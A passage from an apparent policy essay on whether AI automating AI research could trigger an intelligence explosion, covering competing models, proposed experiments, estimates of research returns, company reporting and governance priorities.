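In July 2025 CSET held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently, and it describes four possibilities.

| Model | What AI takes over | What happens to progress |
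|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Eventually all AI research | Productivity rises 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold |
| Fizzle | A growing share | Gains don't compound, and capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Only certain kinds of work | The remaining tasks keep the pace manageable |
| Expanding pie | Many of today's tasks, while new ones appear that only people can do | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

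(Amdahl's law is the rule behind Thorstad's example of a computation that can't become more than ten times faster.)

Each side can explain evidence that seems to favour the other. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a lack of general intelligence, while others blamed the software that connected the models to the computer. When AI automates more tasks, believers expect this to speed up the automation of the rest. Sceptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

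Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute. They are right about the most popular measure, the share of work that AI does. A rising share is evidence against the Amdahl model, but the share would rise in both an explosion and a fizzle. To tell those two apart, we need to know how much progress each unit of research effort brings. To test for the expanding pie, we need different evidence, such as job records that show whether people are doing last year's leftover tasks or work that didn't exist then.

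Suppose a result is five times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as it is otherwise. It should raise a sceptic's credence in an explosion from 1 percent to about 5 percent, and a believer's from 50 percent to 83 percent. Three independent results of that strength would raise the sceptic's credence from 1 percent to 56 percent. Three equally strong results in the other direction would lower the believer's from 50 percent to less than 1 percent. A few good studies could therefore change almost anyone's mind, but only if the two sides had predicted different results.

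Many of the milestones people watch for would not show whether an intelligence explosion is coming. When Field and colleagues asked AI researchers what evidence would change their views, the most common answer was better coding, followed by demonstrations such as the discovery of a new algorithm. AI could do both without an explosion following. It would help if those who expect an explosion and those who doubt it wrote down where their predictions differ before the data arrived.

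### Experiments with chips and agents

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* recommends experiments as the best source of new evidence. The most useful one would separate the contribution of researchers from that of chips, since the numbers of both grew together in the historical data. Academics could give teams of AI agents the same research problem and independently vary the number of agents and the number of chips they have for experiments.

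If a team had a hundred times as many agents but no extra chips, its output would depend on the elasticity of substitution between agents and chips. In the standard formula with equal weights, output only doubles if the elasticity is 0.5, but rises tenfold if it is 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an intermediate case, in which even unlimited AI researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast. In that case, the larger team would produce about six times as much. Forethought also quotes Epoch AI as saying of the elasticity that there is "no good estimate of this key parameter".

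A twofold gain would therefore be good evidence for the sceptics, and a tenfold gain would be good evidence against a serious shortage of chips. But a small gain could also mean that the agents were duplicating each other's work, so the experiment has to vary the number of chips too. If a hundred times as many chips raised the large team's output to nearly a hundred times the original, chips were the constraint. If output hardly rose, duplication was more likely the problem.

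The experiment should also use models of several sizes, to test whether ideas that work in a small model still work in models ten and a hundred times as large. If more of the ideas fail at each step, the case for a software intelligence explosion becomes much weaker. Universities can run the smaller models, but only companies can afford to run the largest.

### Estimating r again, with better data

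The five-week figure in the white paper is based on estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval includes values below 1, and one of those intervals extends down to 0.38. The estimates measure research effort by the number of people who published papers in the area, which is a poor guide to research inside companies that publish little.

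GovAI explains why the true value could be higher or lower than the estimates. Computing power grew over the same period, which may make the estimates too high, but they mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. They also measure how cheaply companies can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how cheaply it can run each one.

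Economists could look for cases in which chips and research effort didn't grow together. US export controls, for example, have limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy. If those companies' software has improved as fast as that of American companies for the same growth in research effort, computing power probably matters less than sceptics think. The comparison would be imperfect, because Chinese companies can learn from American models, but it would have different weaknesses from the existing estimates.

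Estimating r every year with the same method would be more useful than producing one elaborate estimate. A software intelligence explosion would look unlikely if r settled well below 1 even with post-training included. If r stayed near 1.5 while the supply of chips grew more slowly, sceptics would have to rely mainly on arguments about bottlenecks.

### What companies should report

Much of the missing information is inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues name three things they most want to know:

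- how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient inside the companies
- how companies divide research spending among people, data, chips for experiments and running AI researchers
- how much AI contributes directly, for example its share of technical advances

The CSET workshop had somewhat different priorities. Toner and colleagues mark three indicators as both especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can do, the pace of progress in AI research, and researchers' own impressions. They list the division of spending but don't mark it as either. The economists seem right to rank it higher, because the estimated strength of the feedback loop can vary tenfold depending on how much of the budget goes to AI researchers.

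Companies now publish such figures mostly voluntarily. Toner and colleagues think this makes the record patchy, because collecting data takes effort, some of it is commercially sensitive, and companies may prefer to publish what attracts investors. According to GovAI, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

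But compulsory reporting has drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience said companies already share information informally. Strict rules could put the companies' lawyers in charge of what they share, and could lock in a list of indicators that soon goes out of date. A short compulsory list that officials could revise every year would reduce both problems.

### Priorities at 1 percent and at 50 percent

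Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 1 percent chance should favour cheap research that could show the estimate is wrong. Swap tests, repeated estimates of r and better growth models fit this description because they need a few salaries and modest computing power. Someone who gives it a 50 percent chance should favour the same research and also work that has to be finished before an explosion begins.

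Suppose it takes two years to measure the feedback loop well and three years to draft, test and pass a law on automated research. A sceptic should measure first, because the results will probably show that the law isn't needed. If the sceptic is wrong, the law will be ready in five years instead of three. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 50 percent likely should start both now, because a two-year delay is too dangerous, and accept that the legal work may be wasted.

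| Work | At 1 percent | At 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, swap tests and estimates of r | Yes | Yes, with more money and shorter deadlines |
| Standard reports from AI companies | Yes | Yes, with outside auditors working inside the companies |
| Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | Yes, because ordinary AI progress also requires them | Yes, more urgently |
| Help for people who lose their jobs | Yes, for a gradual change | Yes, with plans for a sudden one |
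| Powers to pause automated research | Study the options | Draft the law and rehearse its use |
| Ways to verify an international agreement | A small pilot project | Build and test them now |

The work in the first four rows is worth doing at either credence. Toner and colleagues likewise call preparation for cyberattacks, rapid advances in AI and upheaval in the labour market "low-regret". The participants in their workshop disagreed too much about what was coming to settle on strong recommendations beyond that.

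The white paper is firmer. Its first priority is more visibility into automated research, which falls mostly in the table's top two rows. GovAI compares its proposed auditors to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants.

The second priority is being able to steer and constrain an explosion. Besides the speed limit on capabilities, the proposals include emergency procedures for data centres and isolated networks for some automated research. Governments would also run war games and clarify how they would respond if a rival suddenly scaled up its automated research. Lawyers and political scientists could do much of this work, but computer scientists would have to develop the verification methods.

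The third priority is to help society adapt. GovAI wants emergency plans, AI tools that help one branch of government check another, and access to AI for citizens who want to expose abuses. Much of this would be useful even if AI improved slowly.

The white paper recommends preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. This makes its second priority easier for a sceptic to accept, since a plan doesn't slow any useful research until it is activated. But the paper also warns that a government could use badly designed powers to hold back every company except a favoured one. This could happen without an intelligence explosion, so even someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 1 percent has good reason to study such powers and to oppose enacting them for now.

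Philosophers could help work out which outcomes of recursive self-improvement are most likely, a question that comes before most of these plans. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which companies should go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to making sure that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks some members imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that controls robots and factories, and others one whose ideas people couldn't understand at all. He doesn't know who has thought carefully about which of these is most likely. Such work needs few resources, so it is worth doing at either credence.

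### What universities can and can't do

Universities don't sell shares in an AI company, so they have less to lose by publishing evidence that the loop is weak, or that it is dangerously strong. They can compare several companies, and they have lawyers, economists and philosophers as well as computer scientists. They can also replicate other people's experiments, and the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed badly need replication.

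Academics aren't completely independent, because companies sponsor some of their workshops and employ some of them part-time. Korinek, for instance, lists the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations on the white paper. This doesn't make his work wrong, but it is a reason to have some estimates from people with no such ties.

The lack of computing power is a serious obstacle, though not for every kind of study. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch. The system did so after a single prompt and then tried various improvements, but the resulting model was poor, partly because so little computing power was available. An experiment like this shows that AI can carry out the steps, but not whether it could produce a better successor. Researchers can run swap tests and experiments with teams of agents using models whose weights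 anyone can download. A study that GovAI cites found that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026.

Secrecy is harder to get round. Even METR, which worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, couldn't publish most of its best evidence. National statistical offices have a partial solution for tax and health records. Approved researchers analyse the data in a secure room, and staff check that the results reveal nothing confidential before publication. AI companies could deposit their figures on spending, experiments and progress under similar rules. An outside economist could then publish an estimate of r without revealing how any company trains its models. The companies would still decide what to deposit unless the law required it, and readers would have to trust that the figures were complete.

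Academic publishing is also slow. Toner and colleagues published their report six months after the workshop, and in the meantime OpenAI had released a test of the messier, more realistic work that the report says most tests leave out. For measurements that go out of date this quickly, researchers could publish the method once and update the result every few months, as statisticians do with inflation. Universities would have to reward people for maintaining these measurements, which produces fewer new papers than starting another project.

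Reputation may be less of a problem than it was. Conitzer says academics are still a little more cautious about the future, but that AI can already do so much that the subject no longer requires much speculation. One professor told Field and colleagues that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Academics who habitually criticize may be slow to take up a new idea, but they are well suited to finding flaws in a swap test or an estimate of r.
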